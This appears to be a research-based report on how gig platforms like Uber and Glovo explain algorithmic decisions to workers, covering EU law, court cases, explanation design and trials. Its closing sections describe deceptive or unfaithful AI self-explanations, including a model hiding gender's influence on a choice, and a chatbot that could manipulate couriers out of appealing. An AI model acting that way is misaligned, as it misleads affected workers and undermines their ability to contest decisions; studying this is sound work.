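Couriers may need to make many comparisons to find a contradiction. If one pair of similar couriers in 20 would reveal a contradiction, comparing ten pairs gives a 40% chance of finding at least one, and comparing 60 pairs raises that to about 95%. Few couriers know 60 colleagues with records like their own, which is one reason to collect explanations through a union or another shared system.

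Underlying records let a worker check the facts in an explanation. To check an explanation of a late delivery, she would need to know when the order was ready, when she collected it and when she arrived. To check the platform's share of a fare, she would need to know what the passenger paid and every deduction from it. Consumer Reports (2026) obtained some of this information independently by matching volunteer passengers with drivers and comparing their receipts. It found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of fares.

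Uber objected that the passengers and drivers had been only a few feet apart. It pays drivers partly for the distance to the pick-up, so it would have paid them less than usual and kept more. This is a reasonable criticism, and receipts from ordinary trips would help test it. Uber also complained that Consumer Reports had given it only partial data about passengers' prices, without the times of the requests, and none of the data on drivers' pay. Workers have a similar problem when a platform gives them a conclusion without the records behind it.

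Definitions need to stay the same long enough for workers to compare one month with the next. When a company changes a definition, it could publish the old and new figures side by side for a while. Barocas and colleagues also want companies to disclose how they generate their explanations. The Florence courier would then know whether Glovo had compared her with her own past or with other couriers.

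With independent access to the company's algorithm, an outside examiner could test its decisions directly. The examiner could enter 1,000 invented courier records, change only the acceptance rate in each, and count how many decisions changed. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the company's explanations, although they acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how much examiners can learn from such tests.

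Their advice makes sense for finding discrimination across thousands of decisions. But a courier who has lost her account still needs to know the company's reason. An examiner can also use that reason to decide what to test first.

### The case for keeping details secret

Platforms worry that workers will use explanations to game the system. The risk is greatest when a worker can change a measurement without changing what it is meant to measure. For instance, a platform that revealed exactly how it detects faked locations would help couriers fake them.

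The argument for secrecy is weaker when the easiest way to improve a score is to do the job better. A courier who learns that late deliveries lower her score will probably try to be on time, though she may also start avoiding slow restaurants. The risk of gaming is even smaller when she asks for the record of a past delivery, because she can't change what she did. Secrecy can also backfire. Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a lender's rule made its decisions less accurate.

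Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Barocas and colleagues warn that if people receive enough different explanations, or can explore the effects of many changes, they may be able to reconstruct the model. This would be easy with a score like Glovo's. Four couriers who knew their totals before any final rescaling, and the four parts behind them, could usually work out the weights by solving four equations with four unknowns.

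It is less clear how much the company would lose from disclosure. A competitor would gain little from knowing that customer feedback counts for 33% of a courier's score in Florence, but a good method of forecasting demand might be valuable. The passenger already knows the price of a completed trip, so that is hardly a secret. If a model is valuable, the company could let an examiner test it under a confidentiality agreement.

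Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold some details, particularly about customers. If a courier could connect a thumbs down to an order, she would know the address of the person who gave it. The platform could tell her roughly when the order was and what the complaint was about, but if she made only two deliveries that hour, she might still guess who complained. An independent reviewer could look up the order and check the complaint without telling her who made it.

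Making an explanation more helpful can also threaten the worker's privacy. To recommend the change that would be easiest for Alex, a platform might need to know about Alex's health, family and other jobs. Barocas and colleagues call collecting this much information a "privacy disaster". The platform could instead offer several options and let Alex choose, but that would reveal more of its rule.

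## What rights to explanation and review give workers in practice

A driver who loses her account can sometimes use the law to find out more than the platform chose to tell her. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people rights over their data and over automated decisions since 2018. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, adds rules on algorithmic management. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and most missed the deadline.

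Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber suspended drivers when its systems flagged them for taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares. Suppose a platform suspends a driver for suspected fraud because its software flagged five trips with unusually long routes, but on three of them she was avoiding a closed road. To get her account back, she has to find out which trips the software flagged, show that the roads were closed, and reach someone who can reverse the decision.

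### Notice and reasons

Under the directive, she should have known before the suspension that detours could lead to one. By her first working day, the platform must give her a plain-language written description of its automated systems, including the grounds for suspending accounts and the main factors in automated decisions, with their relative importance. The platform must update her before it makes changes that affect her working conditions, and she can ask for a more detailed description.

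This would help her predict decisions, but a platform could meet the requirement without telling her much. It might disclose that efficient routes count for more than customer ratings, but not that five long routes in a month trigger a suspension. It might also ignore the duty, as Foodinho at first ignored a similar one in Italy.

The platform must also send her written reasons for the suspension by the day it takes effect. Drivers whose case reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023 had received much less. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023), Uber notified them that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, without any personal contact. Our driver would learn from the word "fraud" what the platform had concluded, but not which trips to look up.

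She may get more help from talking to the platform's contact person. The directive requires platforms to provide one with the training and authority to clarify "the facts, circumstances and reasons" behind a decision. She could ask for the dates of the five trips, then check whether roadworks were reported on those days.

### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave the leading ruling on explanations under the GDPR, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court interpreted the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

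A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the CJEU's press release on its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

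The court required companies to explain what they "actually applied", so explanations must by law be faithful. CK had good reason to doubt the one she received. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the profiling behind the refusal apparently treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The full judgment, published on BAILII, requires the company to explain how it reached the result that counted against her.

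An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to have much more information, including the formula, the value the company had assigned to each of her details, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With these she could have checked the calculation herself. The Court of Justice did not make these disclosures a general standard, and held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough.

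The ruling protects people from explanations they can't read, but a plain explanation can also be hard to check. Our driver's platform might write, "We would not have suspended you if you had taken the usual route on two of these trips." She would understand this but still not know whether anyone had considered the road closures. The ruling doesn't stop a company from also providing the formula, and for a weighted sum like Glovo's, the formula and the plain explanation would both fit on a page.

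The court also limited what companies can withhold as trade secrets. A company that objects to disclosing information on these grounds must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Someone independent of the platform would therefore see the information even if a driver never saw all of it.

### Getting the records

The judgment treats the right to check whether personal data are correct as separate from the right to an explanation. The driver should therefore ask for both the platform's reasoning and a copy of her location records. The records might show that the software compared her route with one that was impossible that day.

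Platforms can make it difficult for workers to get their data. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023, partly because it had made drivers' access requests unnecessarily complicated, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*. Even a complete reply to a request can be hard to use, as the British audit of Uber found.

The directive would make this easier because it requires platforms to provide free tools for exporting data, including ratings and reviews, and to send the data directly to someone else if the worker asks. The driver could have it sent to a union with an analyst who has read hundreds of these files.

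### A human reviewer who can overrule the software

The GDPR generally prohibits companies from leaving such a serious decision to software alone. The right to an explanation in CK's case also applies only to decisions that software makes alone, so a company has a reason to claim that a person was involved. Uber made that claim, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in 2023. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the court found that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

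This was one of three linked judgments on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In the second case, which WageIndicator also summarises, British drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated their average ratings. WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers* (2023) describes a request for Ola's "fraud probability score" and for information about how it allocated journeys. The court treated several such processes, including assigning rides and calculating prices, as automated decisions. Drivers may therefore have a right to information even if they have not lost their accounts.

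TaxiPoint reports that the court ordered Uber to tell the deactivated drivers which factors it had considered and their overall weights, and to give them enough information to understand the reasons for its decisions. The drivers were therefore to get both a global and a local explanation, as defined earlier. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also rejected trade secrets as grounds for withholding relevant information.

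Two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, won their case but still did not get a proper explanation. In October 2023 a lower court ruled that Uber had not complied with the order in their cases, although it had sufficiently explained a third driver's deactivation (Silicon Republic, *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*, 2023). Penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from ADCU, the union that backed the case, the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information for commercial reasons.

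In August 2026, the Dutch authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber of €824,990,000, or about $966 million. CNIL, the French data protection authority, worked on the case and confirmed the amount in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's decisions to temporarily suspend drivers for suspected fraud, and to suspend or permanently deactivate them for low ratings.

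Uber said it would appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, while the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022 and includes the fraud suspensions.

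Under the directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, give them the authority to overrule the software, and protect them from dismissal for doing that job. The staffing cost should be manageable. Foodinho blocked accounts about 148 times a day in 2022, and spending five minutes checking each block would have taken about 12 hours of work a day.

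Five minutes might be enough to confirm that a document has expired, but probably not to examine five detours. A reviewer who approves everything could also formally satisfy the rule. Workers' representatives could ask how often reviewers overrule the software. If reviewers reverse only two suspensions in 1,000, either the software is nearly always right or the reviewers aren't really checking. Having someone independent examine 100 of those 1,000 cases would help show which.

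### Correction and appeal

The directive also lets the driver or her representative ask the platform to review the suspension. The platform then has two weeks to send her a precise written reply. If she normally works ten days in a fortnight and earns €120 a day after expenses, a two-week wait costs her €1,200.

If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". That deadline can pass before the platform has to reply to her request for a review. If it suspends her on 1 March and she asks for a review on 8 March, any correction is due by 15 March, but the reply is not due until 22 March. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the platform must correct honest mistakes, because it might argue that it misread a detour without infringing any of her rights. National laws could clear up both points.

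Wrongful deactivations seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The respondents may not be typical of all platform workers.

If the platform refuses to reinstate her, the driver can complain to a regulator or go to court. The directive lets unions and similar organisations act for her, and lets judges order a platform to disclose confidential evidence. If the facts suggest that a platform dismissed a worker for using these rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason.

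All this can take years. More than 170 French drivers were behind the 2020 complaint that led to the €825 million fine, and they waited until 2026 for the decision. The fine does not compensate them, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate lawsuit seeking compensation, according to Reuters.

The collective claim over Uber's pay algorithm, filed in Amsterdam in September 2026, covers drivers in seven European countries. MLex reports that the claimants also allege Uber unlawfully used drivers' past data to train the algorithm. They estimate that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*).

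That estimate is roughly consistent with the fall in hourly pay in the British audit. A driver who lost £3.14 an hour would lose £5,300 over 48 weeks of about 35 hours each. But the audit could not isolate the cause of the fall. It also used data obtained by the group behind the claim, so it does not independently support the estimate.

### Most countries missed the deadline

On 1 December 2026, the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the laws the directive requires. About half of the other 24 EU countries were debating legislation. France had announced that it would miss the deadline, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

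EU directives bind governments, not companies. Until Germany passes a law implementing the directive, a driver in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private platform, though she can still use the GDPR, which applies directly.

Once national laws are in place, most of the rules on algorithmic management will cover self-employed workers as well as employees. This matters for Uber drivers in the Netherlands, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected blanket employee status for them in January 2026 (Eurofound, *Uber ruling*, 2026). But the article on explanations and reviews excludes people who count as "business users" under another EU regulation. That regulation instead requires platforms to disclose how they rank people and to handle complaints (Wang, *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, 2026). Some freelancers will therefore have to work out which law covers them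 before they can request an explanation or review, or make a complaint.

Workers elsewhere may eventually get similar rights from a treaty. On 12 June 2026, the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, adopted Convention 193 on platform work. It gives workers a right to written explanations of significant automated decisions, and to a review with appropriate human involvement if a platform suspends them or refuses to pay. They can also ask to see and correct their data. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) welcomes these rights but calls some of the wording on automated decisions vague. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and by early November none had done so, according to Wang.

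### What Colorado drivers see after a ride

Under the European rights, workers have to ask for an explanation or a copy of the data. Colorado's fare disclosure law gives drivers less information, just the fare and their own pay for each ride, but it requires platforms to send this automatically to both drivers and passengers.

Rostain, writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, gives the example of a passenger who pays $70 for a 41-minute trip and learns that the driver received $25. The driver can see that this was 36% of the fare, but the receipt does not show why the platform divided the fare that way. It also omits the nine minutes the driver spent reaching the passenger. Counting those minutes lowers the driver's pay from about $37 an hour to $30, before petrol and wear on the car. Drivers get the figures only after the ride, when it is too late to decline it.

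Uber sued, arguing that the law forces it to make misleading statements. For example, it argued, an unusually high fee on one ride could anger a passenger even if Uber's average fee is much lower. A federal judge refused to block the law before trial, although he suggested that its rules on when and how prominently some information must be shown might be too burdensome.

Uber also changed its app so that passengers could no longer tip during a ride, and gave drivers the law as the reason. Drivers pointed out that the law requires only that passengers see the fare information before the option to tip. Uber also stopped letting drivers with high acceptance rates choose their preferred work areas. It blamed the law for this too, but many drivers saw it as retaliation.

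Drivers could check the explanation about tipping because it referred to a public document. The law's wording shows that Uber had a choice, but not that Uber meant to punish anyone. Uber also argued that the law had reduced tips by delaying the tip screen, but it offered no data, and some drivers reported higher tips. If tips did fall, Uber's own decision to remove tipping during rides could be the cause.

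### Which oversight tasks the law supports

These rights help a worker contest a decision she already knows about much more than they help her notice an error. The table shows the main legal help available for each task in Europe, assuming that her country has adopted the directive and that its article on explanations covers her.

| Task | Main legal help | What the worker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
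| Predicting decisions | Written list of the main factors and their relative importance | Work out the thresholds and how the factors combine |
| Noticing errors | Copy of her data on request | Suspect a problem, then search the files |
| Diagnosing causes | Explanation and a contact person | Compare the stated reason with her records |
| Contesting outcomes | Written reasons, a reply within two weeks and access to a court | Gather evidence and manage without the income |
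| Checking together | Data transfers and a private way to contact other workers | Find colleagues willing to share data and someone to analyse it |

A suspended driver knows that something has happened, but Wang describes freelancers whose invitations from clients gradually stop coming. The cause could be falling demand, clients' preferences, a change to their own profile or something the platform did. These freelancers have a right to ask for an explanation of a decision, but there may be no single decision to ask about. Wang suggests keeping records that link changes in a worker's ranking to dates and to the work available at the time, which the directive does not explicitly require platforms to do.

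Workers who organise get more help, especially if they are employees. At least every two years, platforms must involve employees' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers. Those representatives can also consult an expert about major changes to the software, and the platform must pay for this if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Representatives of self-employed drivers can see the results of the evaluation, but the directive doesn't give them the right to take part in it or to consult an expert at the platform's expense.

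Collective checks like these can reveal problems that individual explanations would not. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers, because it reduced their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. Deliveroo could have accurately told each of those couriers, "Your score fell because you missed a shift," without any of them learning that the rule also punished people for striking.

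## Building and testing explanations for the people affected

The law can oblige a platform to explain a decision, but it leaves much of the explanation's design open. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that many policy texts do not specify whether explanations should be global or local, or whether people should get them before or after a decision. A designer could settle such questions in five steps: find out what workers believe, compare that with how the system works, pick out the differences that change what workers do, explain those differences, and test the result.

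### Finding out what workers believe

For *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers* (2022), Zhang, Boltz and colleagues held focus groups, interviews and design sessions with 24 drivers, most of whom worked for Uber. When asked how the app assigns rides, seven drivers said only the time to the pick-up mattered. Others thought assignment was random, that the app favoured drivers with higher ratings or reward tiers, or that it took into account who had gone longest without a request. An explanation such as "We consider time to pick-up and other factors" would correct the first group, but it would not address whether ratings or tiers matter.

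The drivers did all agree that the more someone drove, the worse the Quests Uber offered them (Quests are bonuses for completing a set number of trips). One had tested this by staying off an app for a week, and had only sometimes come back to better offers. Uber could confirm or correct this belief in a sentence.

Not every mistaken belief is worth correcting. Suppose a survey of 200 couriers finds that 160 think the app measures distance in a straight line, when it uses riding time. This mistake leads to poor choices that cost each of them about 50p a week, or £80 in total. Only 60 mistakenly think that declining an order reduces their future offers, but each of them loses £15 a week by accepting bad orders, or £900 in total. The explanation should start with declined orders, although fewer couriers are wrong about them.

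A platform might prefer to explain distance first, because couriers accept more orders when they fear a nonexistent penalty for declining them. Workers' representatives should therefore help choose what to explain, and someone independent should check the platform's account of its system.

Asking workers can also show what to leave out of an explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers asked for a trip's direction and approximate length more often than its exact destination, although the researchers had expected them to want full details. One driver worried that showing destinations would lead drivers to avoid some Chicago neighbourhoods.

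### The questions people ask

A survey of beliefs won't reveal things that people have never thought about, so designers also need to know what people would ask. The XAI Question Bank, a list of questions that explanations of AI should answer, came from AI practitioners. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) instead collected questions from 24 people who knew little about AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each had half an hour to ask about either an Austrian algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that detects falls, and then voted on whether to adopt it.

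About 40% of their 388 questions concerned the context of the system or its use, two subjects missing from the practitioners' list. Some of these were practical, such as whether you can shower with the wristband. Others were about why an organisation wanted the system, or what happened when it made a mistake. A counsellor asked, "What are the options for correction?", and a job-seeker asked about a right of appeal. Participants asked many of the technical questions only after the researchers had shown them the practitioners' list.

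*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, by Kolářová and Schmude, recommends adding justifications to explanations to answer questions about an organisation's intentions. For example, a platform could justify a penalty for lateness by saying that customers cancel when food arrives cold.

The answers made nine participants more confident in their vote, but only four said they understood the system better, and six said they understood it less well. One of the six explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." That participant may well have learned something, so a designer who relied on self-rated understanding could reject a good explanation.

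Some participants wanted someone else to understand the system for them. One asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" An explanation should therefore also be useful to whoever a courier takes it to for advice. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, designed an interface for social counsellors who help people contest algorithmic accusations of welfare fraud. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also wanted short explanations that took account of how upsetting the information might be for clients. A union representative helping a courier would probably want much the same.

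### What the technical methods produce

Researchers have developed many methods for interpreting AI models, but most were not designed for couriers. The table shows what four common kinds of method might produce for a courier whose account a platform has restricted. The figures are invented.

| Method | What it might produce | Mainly useful to | What a plain sentence can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Compared with an average courier, lateness added 0.30 to the risk score and ratings added 0.05" | People deciding whether to trust or improve a model | The comparison with an average courier, and any effect that depends on both factors together |
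| Rule | "The model restricts 95% of couriers who have five late deliveries in a week" | People predicting what a model will do in similar cases | The other 5% |
| Counterfactual | "With four late deliveries, the model would not have restricted this account" | People affected by a decision | Other changes that would also have reversed it |
| Internal feature | A pattern of activity inside the model that tends to appear when a courier is unreliable | Researchers studying or auditing a model | Doubt about whether "unreliable" is the right name for the pattern |

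Two well-known attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, fit a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to the one being explained. Their explanations can be hard for people to use. Schmude and colleagues cite a large survey in which SHAP explanations of a robo-adviser's financial recommendations did not improve users' understanding.

Simplifying the output can create new misunderstandings. The rule in the table might become "We restrict couriers with five late deliveries in a week." A courier who knows someone with five late deliveries and no restriction might then suspect favouritism, when her colleague is one of the 5%.

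These methods also take the platform's records as given, which is a more serious problem for someone contesting a decision. They can show that lateness led to a restriction, but not whose fault the lateness was. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (a method that produces rules) give limited help in contesting decisions. It identifies three better grounds for a challenge: a fact about the person is wrong, the decision-maker overlooked evidence that should have overruled the result, or different models disagree about the case.

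### When the restaurant is late

A courier reaches a restaurant at 19:02 on Friday to collect order 12. The food is due at 19:05, but the restaurant doesn't hand it over until 19:24. She rides for 12 minutes and delivers it at 19:36, 16 minutes after the time the platform promised the customer. If the food had been ready when it was due, she would have arrived at 19:17, three minutes early.

The platform counts a delivery as late if it arrives more than ten minutes after the promised time, and restricts an account for three days after five late deliveries in seven days. Order 12 is the worker's fifth late delivery in that period, so the platform restricts her account. It could explain the restriction in four ways.

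| Explanation | Message |
|---|---|
| General rule | "We restrict accounts for three days after five late deliveries in seven days. A delivery is late if it arrives more than ten minutes after the promised time." |
| Specific facts | "We restricted your account because you made five late deliveries this week. The last was order 12, which arrived at 19:36, 16 minutes late." |
| Counterfactual | "We would not have restricted your account if order 12 had arrived six minutes earlier." |
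| Specific facts with records and a route to review | "Order 12 was your fifth late delivery this week. The food was due at 19:05. You reached the restaurant at 19:02, collected the food at 19:24 and delivered it at 19:36. The promised time was 19:20. You can open the records for all five orders here. If a delay was not your fault, reply to Marta in the review team, who can lift the restriction today." |

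All four messages are true. The next table lists the oversight tasks each message should support, based on its content. Only a test with couriers could show whether they would use the messages for those tasks.

| Explanation | Predicting | Noticing errors | Diagnosing causes | Contesting | Checking together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Yes | Only if she keeps her own records | No | Only the rule itself | Yes, if couriers pool their records |
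| Specific facts | A little | Yes, if a delivery time is wrong | No | Shows which order to dispute | A little |
| Counterfactual | For one change | No | May mislead her | No | No |
| Specific facts with records and a route to review | A little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if couriers can share the records |

The counterfactual is the least helpful explanation here. It suggests that she should have been six minutes faster, but after collecting the food she could have saved six minutes only by halving her riding time. "We would not have restricted your account if the restaurant had been on time" would be much more useful. But a method that works by changing the software's inputs can't produce that explanation if the software never uses the collection time.

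She can use the records to show that the restaurant's 19-minute delay made order 12 late. The platform recorded the delivery time correctly, and her objection is that it overlooked this evidence. Without order 12, she has only four late deliveries, too few for a restriction. She can also check whether restaurants caused any of the other four delays.

The fourth message still doesn't tell her how many late deliveries lead to a restriction, so it should include a link to the general rule. Together they are a lot to read, and couriers in China accepted combined explanations less readily than the results for each explanation alone suggested. The platform could show the reason and Marta's contact details first, and the records later.

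### What Privacy International recommends

In January 2025, Privacy International and 11 other organisations sent an open letter, *Time to deliver answers*, to Deliveroo, Just Eat Takeaway and Uber. The letter called for a public register of the algorithms that manage workers, an explanation with every algorithmic decision, and a way for workers and their representatives to test the algorithms. Privacy International followed it with detailed recommendations in March 2026, in *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*.

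Privacy International recommends explanations close to the courier's fourth message. It wants companies to tell workers how many deliveries they should have made on a given date and how many they made, instead of just "your deliveries are slower than expected". Workers should also learn where the data came from, what could have changed the result, and how to reach a human who can arrange a review. For instance, a driver who fails a selfie check should see how closely the photo matched, what match the system required, and how well earlier photos had matched. They should also be able to contest the result immediately or prove their identity another way.

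Workers should also get information about other people in the same position. If a platform suspends someone for faking a location, it should say whether other workers had technical problems with location data. Similarly, the restricted courier would have good evidence that she wasn't to blame if she learned that nine of the 11 couriers who collected from that restaurant after seven o'clock had waited more than 15 minutes.

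The public register would describe each algorithm's purpose, data and updates, and the staff who review its decisions. Companies could rate each factor's importance simply as "high", "medium" or "low". These ratings would be easy to read, but a courier couldn't learn from "lateness: high" that the limit is five. The information about reviewers may be more valuable. In one of Privacy International's invented examples, ten trained people review proposed account terminations and overrule 10% of them.

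A company could provide a separate copy of its algorithm for users to test with invented cases. A union could enter the courier's week twice, changing only the time when the restaurant handed over order 12. If the result stayed the same, the union would know the software ignored that delay. Privacy International also suggests giving users the three latest versions, which would let them see when a rule had changed.

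Privacy International does not present transparency as a "silver bullet", and a detailed message won't help if the reviewer can't or won't act. One driver told Zhang and colleagues that he couldn't work for ten weeks after a mistake in filing his background check, and that support staff sent polite standard replies during that time. In its recommendations, Privacy International doesn't ask companies to test whether workers can use the explanations.

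### Explanations from language models

A chatbot could let the courier ask her own questions. She can check its answers against the order records if it only reports what a separate system did. The answers are harder to check if the chatbot's language model also made the decision, because they then describe the model's own reasoning.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should work out what a user understands and use this to help the user build a better mental model of it. A chatbot designed this way might ask the courier why she thinks the platform restricted her account. If she wrongly blamed the orders she had declined, it could correct that first. The chatbot would then carry out the first few design steps separately for each person.

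Kim and colleagues propose this approach but did not test it on users. They acknowledge that it depends on a cooperative model, and that a conversation may miss important behaviour if the model is deceptive. A platform could also misuse an honest model. A chatbot that can identify what a courier has misunderstood could help her appeal or talk her out of appealing, depending on its instructions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model end the conversation with a written summary, which the courier could show to her union.

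Chen, Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users a chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The estimates come from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise a characteristic from activity inside the model, rather than from the chatbot's own account. Users could also change an estimate and see how the chatbot's answers changed.

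Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education matched people's own descriptions 78% of the time. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set the socioeconomic estimate to "low", and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Even a wrong estimate could help explain the chatbot's responses. When the dashboard classified one man as female, he could see why the chatbot was recommending dresses.

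The controls let participants test one change at a time while keeping the request the same, which a driver can't easily do on a ride-hailing app. But 16 of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and none of them stood to lose income.

### Can a model explain its own decisions?

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard partly because they considered language models unreliable at explaining their own answers. In 2025, Kim and colleagues similarly wrote that models "do not know why they behave as they do". More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging.

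Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared how well observers predicted a model's answers with and without its explanation. For example, an observer who knew whether a model thought one patient had heart disease predicted what it would say about another who differed in one or two details. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

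gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 70% to 76% counts as a 20% gain, because it covers 6 of the 30 percentage points between 70% and 100%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They also varied by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain was only 2 to 4 percentage points lower. The difference was consistent, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that another model's explanations lack, but most of the gain did not depend on this information.

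Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 15% of cases for the weakest models and 7% for the leading ones, every observer made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Gender had evidently affected its choice, but the explanation did not mention gender.

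Most of the misleading explanations were not like this example. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race and age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts and were not hiding prejudice.

A counterfactual explanation from a model is easier to check. If a model restricts a courier with five late deliveries, and its explanation is that it would not have done so with four, a tester can change five to four and run it again. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method and a similar one, in which the tester blanks out the words listed as important in the model's explanation and checks whether its answer changes. A courier would need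 access to a test version of the system to use either method.

An explanation can pass such a test even if the reason it gives is a bad one, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) separates faithfulness from whether a model relies on evidence that people would consider relevant. For example, a faithful explanation might show that the model would have taken no action against an account if the courier had lived in a different postcode. The courier would then have grounds for a complaint.

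### Scoring an explanation

Mayne and colleagues used five language models as observers instead of people. Schmude and colleagues' first study asked people to vote on systems that had not made decisions about them, and the drivers in Zhang and colleagues' study proposed designs but did not try them out. None of these studies measured how many mistakes workers found when given an explanation of a real decision about their own accounts.

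A trial could approximate this without wrongly restricting anyone's account. Researchers could randomly assign couriers to different explanations and show each courier 40 practice decisions, ten with planted errors, such as blaming the courier for a restaurant's delay. The couriers would mark the decisions they thought were wrong and appeal against them to reviewers who didn't know where the errors were. They would also predict the outcomes of some new cases. The table gives invented average scores for three explanations.

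| Measure | Short message | Records and review route | Records, review route and general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases predicted correctly | 60% | 63% | 84% |
| Planted errors found (of 10) | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| False alarms (of 30 correct decisions) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Planted errors reversed on appeal (of 10) | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In this example, the records help couriers find errors but barely improve their predictions. Adding the general rule raises correct predictions from 63% to 84%. A trial with a single combined score could hide this difference, and the platform might then drop the rule to save space.

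Counting false alarms matters because a courier could find every error by objecting to all 40 decisions. With the short message, two of a courier's five objections are right, compared with seven out of ten with the records. The last row shows that, even with the records, only five of the seven errors couriers find are reversed, so the platform should look at how its reviewers handle the other two. Researchers should also count the correct decisions that reviewers reverse, in case reviewers are approving every appeal.

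The trial wouldn't have to be very large. If 40% of couriers would find a particular error with one explanation and 60% with another, a trial with about 95 couriers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Yang and colleagues recruited nearly six times as many people for their experiment on acceptance.

To test whether workers can check a system together, researchers could put couriers in groups of six and give each courier an explanation that looks reasonable by itself, but plant an error that shows up only when the group compares all six. For instance, the platform might have excused a restaurant's delay for four of the couriers but not for the other two. The score would be the share of groups that noticed the error. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' sessions already had questions of this kind, including whether Uber makes a Quest harder to finish as a driver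 gets close to the target. One driver suggested pooling everyone's data from the last hours of their Quests to find out.

Practice cases can't show whether couriers would appeal when their own income is at stake. To find out, independent reviewers could re-examine a random sample of real restrictions, including those that nobody contested. Suppose they estimate that 100 of a platform's 1,000 restrictions were wrong, and that 40 of those 100 couriers appealed and 30 won. The platform could truthfully report that 75% of justified appeals succeeded, although it had corrected only 30% of its mistakes. Researchers could then ask some of the 60 who never appealed whether they had missed the error, couldn't prove it, or had decided that a three-day restriction wasn't worth the trouble.
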